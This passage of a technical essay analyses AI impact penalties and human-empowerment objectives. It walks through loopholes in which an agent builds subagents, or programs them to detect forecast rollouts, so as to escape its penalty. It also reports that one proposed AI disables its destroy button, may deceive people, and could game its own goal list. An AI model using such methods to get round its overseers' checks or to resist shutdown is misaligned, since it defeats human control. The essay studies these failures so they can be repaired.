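Armstrong adds that the result depends partly on how one describes the world. One can model a robot that can't go south as having one fewer action, or as being in a new state where "go south" has the same effect as doing nothing. Under the second description, the set of actions never changes, and the agent is formally time-consistent. But it still has the same reason to put itself in the restricted state, so the relabeling doesn't remove the problem.

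In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sudhanshu Kasewa asks whether an agent can restrict itself in a way that is missing from the model's list of actions. If a robot can break its own legs, a correct model should include that action. Leaving it out would be a design mistake separate from choosing a bad reward. This is a fair criticism of examples in which the restriction carries no penalty and comes from outside the model. But including the action doesn't by itself make the restriction unattractive, because the agent would still weigh the penalty for breaking its legs against the penalties it would avoid later.

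Kasewa also argues that the trick depends on who calculates the penalty. An outside evaluator could calculate it as if the agent had no restrictions. But if evaluators accept the agent's word about its restrictions, the agent might promise never to do anything with a high penalty. They would then leave all those actions out of the calculation, and the penalty would almost disappear.

But to ignore restrictions, the evaluator would have to separate those an agent places on itself from ordinary changes in its abilities, because a robot with broken legs really can't walk to the red button. Ignoring restrictions also wouldn't help against a subagent. In the gridworld, A still has its legs and all its actions while the subagent passes the red button. An evaluator who ignored every restriction on A would still find A eight steps away and calculate a penalty of zero.

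## Repairing the penalty

A penalty on gains in attainable utility misses a subagent because its formula varies only the first agent's choices. Most proposed repairs change what counts as an outcome or whose abilities count, while others change what the penalty compares.

### Auxiliary goals that count anyone's actions

In Armstrong's first example of the problem, a robot could learn to teleport by stepping on certain squares. The only auxiliary reward was for this robot to reach a red button, which it could do only by teleporting. The penalty kept the robot away from the squares, but its subagent went straight to one.

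In the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna gave two reasons why the penalty missed this. The reward didn't count button presses by the subagent, and the subagent never pressed the button. Krakovna proposed combining inaction rollouts with rewards that count an event no matter who causes it. Designers could choose the rewards so that any subagent would achieve at least one of them. For example, they could reward every state of the world except the one before the subagent existed.

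This repair changes what counts as an outcome and uses a forecast of what the subagent will do, but it still varies only the agent's choices. It detects subagents that actually achieve an auxiliary goal. However, describing outcomes impersonally is not enough. In the later gridworld, the reward already counts any robot that steps on the red button, yet the subagent still passes one step away without penalty.

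Krakovna's catch-all reward would register the subagent, but also every other change to the state. At γ = 0.9, an agent in the original state can leave it at the next step and collect 9. In any other state, it can collect 10 by staying away from the original one. The difference is 1 whether the agent has built a powerful subagent or moved a cup.

Armstrong replied that the proposal requires a general definition of a subagent, which he called a "very tricky unsolved problem" and suspected was unsolvable. Krakovna answered that designers need only recognise the original state, which seems right for this particular reward. Armstrong's other reply is harder to answer. Designers will set the penalty low enough for the agent to do something useful, so a subagent has to incur a larger penalty than the safe ways of doing the task. But a clever subagent can control the auxiliary rewards very finely.

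Rollouts can even make delegation more attractive. In Krakovna's example, a car is driving on a winding road. If the driver does nothing at a bend, the car crashes, so every turn of the wheel changes the forecast and incurs a penalty. An agent that builds a subagent to drive can do nothing itself and avoid these repeated penalties.

Armstrong's post *(In)action rollouts* describes how an agent can get around the forecasts, which assume that it does nothing for some turns and then pursues an auxiliary goal. The agent can program its subagent to keep the auxiliary values at their baseline level if events follow this pattern, and to do as it likes otherwise. The agent then makes a tiny movement that incurs almost no penalty and that the forecasts don't include. The subagent can infer from this movement that it is not in a forecast, so almost all its restrictions lapse.

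Krakovna doubted that a subagent could hold the values steady for every goal and every length of rollout unless it did nothing. Armstrong answered that this depends on how early the subagent can recognise the pattern. If it has to wait, it must stay ready to control many different rewards, so the penalty favours subagents that gain such control quickly. The trick requires a very capable subagent, which is also the kind that designers most need to restrain.

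### World variables in place of abilities

Another repair is to penalise changes in the world, as the "twenty billion questions" approach does, rather than changes in anyone's abilities. The formula then does not vary anyone's choices, and creating a subagent gives the agent no advantage if the baseline is the agent having done nothing since the start.

The drawback is that unused capabilities go unpenalised. If the only variable is whether someone has pressed the red button, the subagent can learn to teleport freely as long as it leaves the button alone. The original robot can do the same, so it no longer needs a subagent.

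Designers can reduce this problem by including some capabilities among the variables. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for an AI that must leave its off-switch working. The AI can't observe the whole state of the world, so the penalty compares its beliefs before and after an action:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb E_{S\sim b}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]-\mathbb E_{S\sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]\Big|$$

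Here b is the AI's belief about the state S before the action, b′ is its belief afterwards, and each u⁽ⁱ⁾ gives the state a score between 0 and 1. Nayebi presents the formula as an extension of attainable utility preservation, but it is closer to "twenty billion questions" because it contains no maximum over policies.

One of the scores can be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Breaking the switch then raises the penalty even if nobody ever tries to use it. With 100 scores, breaking the switch would add only 0.01 to the average, but Nayebi also gives the switch a separate term with a larger weight. This works only for capabilities that designers have thought of.

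*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the agent's attainable utilities with scores from outside evaluators, such as smaller AI models.

### Counting the subagent's power

The most direct repair is to vary the subagent's choices along with the agent's. When the subagent stands one step from the red button, the penalty then includes the gain of 0.47 that it previously omitted. This closes the loophole in the gridworld, but it requires someone to decide what counts as a subagent.

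Armstrong illustrates the difficulty in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* by replacing the subagent with a boulder that the agent sets rolling down the short corridor, past the red button. Calculating the boulder's attainable utility would require supposing that it "decided" to turn south, which makes no sense. But a robot with a fixed program that takes it straight down the corridor can't turn south either. Momentum keeps the boulder on its path, as programming does the robot, and both follow the laws of physics.

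One could answer that a small change to the robot's program would send it to the button, whereas the boulder would need a large push, but this is a difference of degree, and designers would have to choose a cutoff. *Agents and Devices* (2018) replaces the cutoff with a probability. It assumes that any physical system can be described as an agent pursuing a goal or as a device responding mechanically to its inputs. The method finds the goal that best explains the system's behaviour and the mechanical rule that best explains it, then compares their fit.

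*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that no test for agency can avoid arbitrary choices, such as where to draw a system's boundary and what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal. A penalty could still fix these choices by convention. But the penalized agent would then have a reason to build systems that the convention classifies as devices rather than agents, and a robot that drives straight down a corridor already looks much like a device.

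More recent proposals avoid the definition by assuming that designers know which actions create agents. They aim at corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts shutdown and changes to its goal. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, assumes a known set of actions that create agents that are not corrigible. Nayebi's model includes an explicit "spawn" action, and every agent created this way inherits the original AI's values. If subagents inherited an impact penalty too, the robot in the corridor would be penalized for its own gain of 0.47.

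In Armstrong's gridworld, though, the agent assembles its subagent from three nearby pieces using only ordinary movements, with no separate "spawn" action. Checking the finished subagent isn't a general solution either, because Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checks over a limited number of steps are still possible.

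Separate penalties also miss what several subagents could do together. Suppose two robots each have half of a key, and each is programmed never to use its half. Each has an attainable utility of 0 because it couldn't open a door by changing its own policy alone, even though the two together could open any door.

The penalty has to include the machines that the AI builds and exclude the people whose power it is meant to protect. Varying everybody's choices would remove the need to sort agents from subagents, but it would also count the person. In the hall, a penalty on gains in joint power would then be 0 when the AI takes the key.

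### Removing the comparison with inaction

Koen Holtman, who has worked on impact measures of his own, similarly argued that the penalty has a loophole because it does not distinguish between people and subagents. He traced the loophole mainly to the comparison with doing nothing. Once a subagent is pursuing an auxiliary goal, the goal will be achieved even if the agent does nothing, so the comparison shows no change. Holtman considered removing the comparison from the formula, which would leave a penalty on the agent's total attainable utility.

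The deletion stops the agent from cancelling all later penalties by doing nothing, but it doesn't change whose choices vary or what counts as an outcome. It also doesn't help in the corridor, where the agent's attainable utility for the red button stays at 0.43 while the subagent walks past.

Holtman also saw that, as a serious side effect, the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at achieving the auxiliary goals. This could happen in the hall. With one auxiliary goal per door, the AI's average attainable utility is 9 if it takes the key, 2.25 if it leaves the key to the person, who opens door two, and 0 if it drops the key down a drain. Dropping the key therefore gets the lowest penalty, although it leaves everyone powerless.

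Turner partly disagreed, replying that the change would stop people from pursuing the goals, not from becoming able to pursue them. He reads the formula correctly, since the person could open any of the four doors but only door two adds to the AI's total. His reply is not very reassuring, though, because destroying the key is an easy way to stop the person from opening door two.

Turner thought the idea "pretty decent" if the agent can observe only part of the world. Presumably, auxiliary goals about the agent's own observations would then not restrict people who are out of its sight. A subagent could escape the penalty in the same way by working in another room.

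Holtman doubted that any short formula would be robust in complicated environments. He compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase. The answer depends on the son's age and much else, and people use an elaborate set of rules to settle such cases. Turner called responsibility a red herring and said that simple measures already worked in complex environments. The SafeLife results support him on side effects, though not on subagents.

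### Penalising progress on the agent's own task

In 2020, Turner proposed a different repair, prompted by a loophole much like Armstrong's. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is for the agent to stay switched on. The agent could build a machine that would hold the agent's chance of survival at its original level if the agent ever tried to maximise survival. The agent's measured power would then stay constant while its real power grew.

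Turner reasoned that an agent gains power in order to achieve its own goal. He therefore replaced the auxiliary goals with the agent's main reward function, R, and after several adjustments arrived at this penalty:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb E[V^*_R(s_a)]-\mathbb E[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here s_a is the next state if the agent takes action a, and s_∅ is the next state if it does nothing. The numerator leaves out the immediate reward, so the agent can collect rewards without penalty as long as it doesn't become better placed to collect more. The numerator also ignores losses, because a cautious agent will often pass up opportunities. The denominator is what the agent would lose by waiting one step. Turner added it because the last small gains in attainable utility might come from taking power away from people.

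In a test with an off-switch, Turner's earlier penalty without rollouts failed to protect the switch at every λ up to 1, while the revised penalty failed only at λ up to 0.125.

Because of the denominator, the fraction is exactly 1/γ for every optimal action if R depends only on the state and waiting isn't optimal. An agent therefore gets the same penalty whether its best next step is to boil water or to seize a factory. This supports Krakovna's objection that the agent would probably either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ.

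Krakovna also objected that the new penalty gives up protection against side effects. Suppose an AI's task is to design new viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would discourage the AI from reading biology textbooks, because that would make it better at the task, but not from letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, if the escape didn't help it design more viruses. Turner replied that he was concerned with power-seeking by superintelligent systems, and accepted that the new version was unsuitable for SafeLife and similar problems.

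The revision still varies only the agent's choices. Turner hoped this would no longer matter, since an agent that kept its attainable utility low would also give up its chance to do better at its own task. But Armstrong found a way for the agent to build a subagent without incurring a penalty. Suppose the subagent will be ready on turn 10 and needs five turns for the task. The agent programs it to hold the agent back for one turn before starting the task if it is ready on time, and to start at once if it is a turn late. Either way, the subagent finishes the task on turn 16, so continuing to build is never better than pausing and the numerator stays at zero. Once the subagent is working, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty. Turner largely agreed that the underlying problem remained, because an agent can still change its measured power by restricting its own future actions.

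### Measuring what people can attain

The remaining repair is to vary the choices of the people whose power the penalty should protect. Turner defined impact on a person as a change in how well that person can achieve their goals, and used the agent's abilities only as an easier proxy.

The table compares this repair with the others in the hall. In the baseline, the AI does nothing, and the person picks up the key and opens door two. If the AI takes the key, it will open door two. The robot ignores everyone. The figures are averages over the four door goals at γ = 0.9, except in the row for twenty billion questions.

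| What the penalty counts | AI takes the key | Robot takes it, will open door two | Robot takes it, will open door three | AI drops it down the drain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's gains | 6.75 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Gains of the AI and its robot together | 6.75 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0 |
| Everybody's joint gains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest change in the probability of any combination of open doors (twenty billion questions) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
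| The person's losses | 6.75 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 9 |

Only the last penalty registers all four actions. It also doesn't require a definition of a subagent, because the robot affects the calculation only through what it will do. A boulder that blocked the person's way would count just as much. The baseline still has to be inaction since the start, or a version with adequate rollouts.

An early critic of attainable utility preservation objected that an AI penalised for changing what people can attain would never help anyone. If the AI repaired the lock on a fifth door, for example, the person's attainable utility for opening that door would rise from 0 to 9, and a penalty on all changes would penalise this gain as much as a loss of the same size. Turner replied that people can switch off an AI whose actions they dislike, which gives it a reason to prefer actions they approve of. A simpler answer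 is to penalise only losses. The AI can then help without a penalty, although the penalty gives it no reason to do so.

A penalty on people's losses still has loopholes. Suppose the AI takes the key but will open any door that the person names in a code they have never heard of. For each of the four doors, the person has some policy that would open it, so their attainable utility hasn't fallen, although in practice they have lost control. Armstrong describes an extreme case in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, where a subagent locks the original agent in a box and promises to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. With a penalty on people's losses, the person would be the one in the box. Calculating attainable utility from the policies that people would really follow avoids this, but requires forecasting how they would pursue each goal.

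Designers must also decide whose losses count. Yang and colleagues point out that research on side effects has mostly dealt with passive things, such as broken or unreachable objects, rather than bystanders who act for themselves. A penalty that counts only the owner's losses would let the AI take the key from anyone else.

In the comments on Vika's post about baselines, Turner said that an AI shouldn't need to account for other agents' power directly, as long as it doesn't gain much power itself. Holtman thought that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when agents with different goals share an environment. He argued that researchers need a model of how much power each party has, even if the AI's reward function never refers to it. The table supports Holtman. When the robot takes the key and will open door two, it has gained no power by its own measure, and the person's loss appears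 only when someone calculates what the person can still do.

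## Making human power the objective

A penalty on people's losses can stop an AI from taking the key, but it gives the AI no reason to help anyone. Some researchers therefore make human power the AI's goal. The measure is still indexical, but it tracks people's power instead of the AI's.

The idea comes from work on AI assistants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward, so that it could help without guessing what the person wanted. Twenty people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot that used a substitute for empowerment that was quick to compute, the spread of positions that random actions would lead to. They landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the extra term. When the term had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. In *Learning to Assist Humans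 without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues used neural networks to estimate effective empowerment. In tests with simulated people, their assistant scored higher than a random one in all three kitchens of the cooking game Overcooked. They warned that such an assistant might oppose choices that rule out others, such as having a child, which limits where a family can go on vacation.

### From attainable goals to bits

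Heitzig and Potham start from goals, which empowerment leaves out. Their AI uses a list of goals a person might have and a model of what the person would do to pursue each one, rather than estimating what the person wants. The 2025 version of the objective contained one model of human habits and errors, while the August 2026 version accepts any model.

A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which door three is open. Person h's capability for goal g is

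$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and not in } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb E\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average is over the next state, s′, assuming that the person behaves as the model predicts for someone who wants g and that the AI follows its own policy. Other people also behave as the model predicts, averaged over their possible goals. Capability is therefore the discounted probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it.

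This formula does not take a maximum over policies, so an AI's readiness to obey orders in a code the person doesn't know adds nothing to the person's capability.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all goals:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. The table applies this to the hall, with one goal per door and no discounting.

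| Situation | Probability of getting the wanted door | The person's power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person has the key | 1 | 2 bits |
| The person has the unreliable key | 0.7 | 0.97 bits |
| The AI has the key and obeys the person | 1 | 2 bits |
| The AI has the key and always opens door two | 1 for door two, 0 for the others | 0 bits |
| The AI has the key and opens a door at random | 1/4 | −2 bits |

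The exponent rewards reliability. An unreliable key to four doors is worth slightly less than a reliable key to two, which gives 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham chose ζ = 2 partly for symmetry. With this value, power is as far below zero when chance decides everything as it is above zero when the person decides everything. The person has no influence in either of the last two rows, yet the person's power differs by 2 bits between them, so an AI with this objective would impose door two rather than draw lots.

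### What the axioms settle

The next steps combine the power of all people at one moment, P, and then over time and uncertainty, L:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

The parameters ξ, η and ρ control how strongly the AI avoids inequality between people, inequality over time, and uncertainty. The AI's discount factor is γ_r. Heitzig and Potham derive these forms from axioms, but the axioms determine some steps more firmly than others.

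| Step | Main axioms | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One goal | Capability is 0 only if the goal is out of reach and 1 once the person attains it. Before that, it depends continuously on the capabilities at the next step. | A transformed average of the next capabilities. A plain average times a discount factor is the simplest choice. |
| All goals | Labels don't matter, and unreachable goals add nothing. Reliability is better, and an equal delay to all goals doesn't change the ranking. Power in independent situations adds up. | The formula for individual power, with ζ above 1 |
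| All people | Everyone counts alike, and adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. | The formula for P, with ξ above 0 |
| Time | Earlier power counts for more, and equal delays don't change the ranking. | Three possible forms. The authors choose the one that favors steady power. |
| Uncertainty | Only the probabilities of different futures matter, and equal delays don't change the ranking. | Three possible forms. The authors choose the one that favors certainty. |

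In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham called their choice of the logarithm for individual power "somewhat arbitrary". In the 2026 version, the logarithm follows from the axiom that power is additive across independent situations.

The formula for P gives great weight to a person's last bit of power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each. If one of them falls to 0 bits, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. If ξ = 2 and four people have 1 bit each, no gains to the other three can make up for one person falling to 0 bits.

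The formula for L can score a future that ends early better than a long one, because each further moment adds to the sum inside the logarithm and a smaller sum is better. With ξ = η = ρ = 1 and γ_r = 0.9, one person who keeps 2 bits for a very long time gives a sum of about 2.5. If everything ends at the next step, in a final state where the person has 0 bits, the sum is 1.15. Modelers need to avoid this fault, and can do so by letting final states repeat, which raises the second sum to 9.25.

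### The AI's choice about the key

The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2 raised to β_r times the long-term power that the action leads to, so it doesn't always take the action with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham prefer this soft maximization because their metrics will probably miss some important aspects of power, and a full maximizer might sacrifice those aspects completely.

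Suppose the key is on the table, the AI considers only the person's power at the next step, and all the other parameters are 1. If the AI leaves the key, the person has 2 bits of power. If it takes the key, it will open a door at random, because the person has the same power whichever door is open. The person then has −2 bits. The AI is therefore 16 times as likely to leave the key as to take it, and leaves it 94% of the time.

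The AI's indifference between doors causes a problem if it already has the key and the person calls out a number. The AI then has no reason to comply, because all four outcomes give the person the same power. If the AI can make a binding promise beforehand to obey, the person's power rises from −2 to 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to make such commitments whenever it can.

With that promise, the objective gives the same score whether the AI or the person has the key. The objective doesn't include the AI's own power, so it doesn't directly penalize the AI for gaining control. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the AI might acquire more power for itself than it gives to people, for example through research that only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this would be a problem if people also gained power.

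### Menus, confirmations and off-switches

In one of several other simple situations that Heitzig and Potham analyze, their AI decides how many options to offer someone who makes mistakes. Suppose the person is five times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With ζ = 2, the best menu has four options and gives the person 0.64 bits of power, compared with 0.47 bits for two options and 0.35 for ten.

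The AI would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants one of two things done but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the process starts again if they fail to confirm. With γ_h at 0.99, their capability is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. One confirmation is best because the delays and failed confirmations added by a second would lower capability more than the mistakes it prevents.

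The results for shutdown are less reassuring. In this example, the AI can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button adds to the person's power because they might want to press it, but they lose the AI's help if they do. In most cases, the AI disables the destroy button because that loss would be permanent. It leaves the pause button working unless the person would press it too often or the AI's help is too valuable.

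In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, the AI's help is worth 10 bits, and the AI accepts the pause button if the chance of being paused is below about 1 in 11 at each step. But they calculate this limit by raising the number of bits to a power, whereas their formula for long-term power raises 2 to the number of bits. Using that formula with ξ = η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, the limit is about 1 in 1,000 for 10 bits of help and about 1 in 3 for 2 bits, so the AI tolerates less interruption as it becomes more useful. Heitzig and Potham call it corrigible, but an AI that disables its destroy button isn't corrigible in the usual sense of accepting shutdown.

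They suggest having the AI assume that it might break down at any time, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it. This assumption might also make a pause less disruptive, although they don't calculate how it would affect the buttons.

Their other predictions are informal. They expect the AI to follow social norms, because people assume others will follow them when making plans. It would usually divide resources equally, and would provide dangerous tools only if it thought people were unlikely to use them to harm themselves or others. It might also deceive people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for differences between what people believe about others' behavior and what the AI predicts.

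### How goal attainment relates to empowerment

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between a person's goal, G, and the resulting sequence of states, τ. It measures how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. For one person with N possible goals, they proved that

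$$B(s)\ \le\ I(G;\tau\mid s)\ \le\ I(A_h\to\tau\mid s)\ \le\ \mathfrak E_h(s)$$

B is a minimum calculated from individual power. It is followed by goal revelation, the directed information from the person's actual actions to the states, and the person's closed-loop empowerment.

The first inequality holds because, if people usually attain their goals, an observer can usually identify those goals by guessing that people wanted whatever they got. The states must therefore contain information about the goals. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the success rate into a minimum number of bits of that information. The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over policies, and the person's actual behavior is one of them.

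When individual power is between 0 and log₂N, the minimum is

$$B=\frac{2^{I_h}}{N}\,I_h+\Big(1-\frac{2^{I_h}}{N}\Big)\log_2\frac{N-2^{I_h}}{N-1}$$

and for lower values it is 0. The proof assumes that all goals are equally likely and that no sequence of states satisfies two of them. A person with a reliable key has 2 bits of all four quantities. With the unreliable key and ζ = 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow, all four are 0.64 bits. With ζ = 2, B falls to 0.19 bits and the others don't change.

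The inequalities hold in only one direction. High individual power guarantees goal revelation and empowerment, but neither guarantees that people can attain their goals.

### Two ways to score well without helping

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example, easily adapted to the hall, in which influence has nothing to do with anyone's goals. Suppose the AI can either let the person walk through any of the four doors or give them a panel of seven lamps to switch on and off. If it chooses the panel, the doors stay locked. The person has three steps, and all their possible goals concern the doors.

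With the panel, the person has eight choices at each step: flip one of the lamps or wait. That makes 512 sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors, they can go through one of four doors at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall. That makes 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. An AI that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the panel, even though the person can't reach any goal with it. Goal revelation is 0 bits with the panel and 2 bits with the doors.

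This is consistent with a theorem by Myers and colleagues, who showed that greater effective empowerment guarantees people a greater minimum average reward if the horizon is long enough. Their theorem assumes that people's rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, so the lamps would matter as much as anything else.

Goal revelation fails in a different way. Suppose each of two buttons produces its labeled outcome 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal. If the AI swaps the wires, each button produces the wrong outcome 90% of the time. The observer still learns 0.9 bits, because the outcome identifies the goal equally well. But the person's capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and B falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

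Empowerment also stays the same when the AI swaps the wires. The swap harms the person only while they still trust the labels, because once they notice it, they can press the other button. Capability therefore reflects this harm only if the AI's model of the person correctly predicts how quickly they would notice.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In each state, the person had eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and B 0.274 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best state in 57.8% of environments, while goal revelation and B agreed in 41.8%. With 50 states to choose from, they would agree by chance only about 2% of the time, not the 50% implied by the researchers' comparison to a coin flip. However, every outcome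 in these environments was a possible goal and no wires crossed, so neither failure could occur.

They propose a related formula for monitoring AI systems after release. It needs only the share of interactions in which people got what they wanted, p, and the share in which they would have got it by chance, q:

$$I(G;\tau\mid s)\ \ge\ p\,\big[\log_2 p-\log_2 q\big]+(1-p)\,\big[\log_2(1-p)-\log_2(1-q)\big]$$

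If people get the door they want 70% of the time, when luck alone would give them a 25% chance, the result is 0.64 bits. A monitor must also check that the success rate p is above the chance rate q, because the result is still 0.42 bits when people never get the door they want.

The formula assumes that all goals are equally common, which seriously limits its use for detecting a gradual loss of power. If the AI always opens door two and people have learned to want nothing else, the success rate in the logs is 100% and the formula gives 2 bits, although people have no influence.

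### Bystanders

When an objective refers to particular people's power, it matters which people it includes. Yang and colleagues, in a study first titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested assistants in 400 random layouts on a 5-by-5 grid. The user and the bystander each took the shortest path to a goal and received a new goal on reaching it. The table shows how often the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

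| What the assistant can do | Assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment | Assistant that infers the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal or stood in a narrow gap between boxes. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The 96% figure comes from assistants that repeatedly froze the bystander to keep them out of the user's way. Empowerment-maximizing assistants had less reason to do this, perhaps because their calculations assumed that the bystander would move at random.

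The study's definition counts any decrease, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score about 50%. Only the 96% figure is far above that. The random assistant presumably also froze the bystander sometimes, which would make the 27% figure look better than it should. On the other hand, the program that generated the layouts surrounded the user with boxes and placed the rest away from the bystander's path, so moving boxes could easily help the user but had less chance of helping the bystander.

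Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment. They call this joint empowerment, although it adds two indexical measures instead of treating both people's actions as one. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell.

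Maximizing the sum of people's effective empowerment wouldn't protect the bystander in the hall. Suppose again that the AI has the key and that the user and the bystander each call out a door. The sum is 0.9 bits if the AI tosses a coin to decide whom to obey and 2 bits if it always obeys the user. Heitzig and Potham's formula ranks the coin higher. With the coin, each person has 0.64 bits of individual power. If the AI always obeys the user, the user has 2 bits and the bystander has −2. With ξ = 1, P is −0.36 for the coin and −2.09 for always obeying the user. But if the bystander isn't on the AI's list of people, P is 0.64 for the coin and 2 for always obeying the user, so the AI obeys the user.

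### Groups and new people

Listing everyone still leaves out what people can do as a group. Suppose each voter in a large two-option election expects the others to be equally likely to vote either way. Each voter then has about a 1/2 chance of getting the result they want, whichever it is. With ζ = 2, this gives each voter about −1 bit of individual power. If a ruler always imposed the first option, every voter would have 0 bits because that result would be certain, so the objective would favor abolishing the election.

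The voters control the result together, which a measure of joint power would reflect. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that P could include the collective power of every group, calculated from the goals its members might share. They don't develop the idea, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of people.

Adding people to the population also lowers P. With ξ = 1, one person with 2 bits gives a P of 2, while two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1. This follows from the axiom that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged, since adding anyone less powerful must then lower it. This doesn't matter for a fixed population, but an AI that could affect how many people are born would have a reason to prevent births. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics, and of deciding who counts as human, when their objective covers very large populations.

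### The list of goals as a loophole

Individual power avoids the mistake with the lamps only because the list of goals leaves the lamps out. Suppose the list also includes each of the 128 patterns the seven lamps can show. Given enough time, a person with the panel can produce any of them, which gives 7 bits. A person with the doors can attain four door goals and the one pattern already showing, which gives 2.3 bits. The AI now chooses the panel, as an empowerment maximizer would.

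Whoever writes the list therefore decides much of what the AI will do. Heitzig and Potham note that the list might include many more variations of some goals than of others. They suggest treating every state in the AI's world model as a possible goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But this includes the lamps again if the model represents them, and it makes the result depend on how finely the model divides the world.

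The danger is greater if the AI can influence the list of goals or the model. It could then raise its score by adding easy goals instead of helping anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say an AI maximizing capability can exploit the choice of goals in this way, and they examine the problem in a separate manuscript. Heitzig and Potham also worry that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lists of goals, especially an overly optimistic model of human behavior.

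In 2025, Heitzig and Potham suggested that softly maximizing human power might be safer than directly maximizing a utility function. In their 2026 paper, they still considered this possible, but called for thorough independent attempts to make the whole approach fail and for tests with real people in large environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself.
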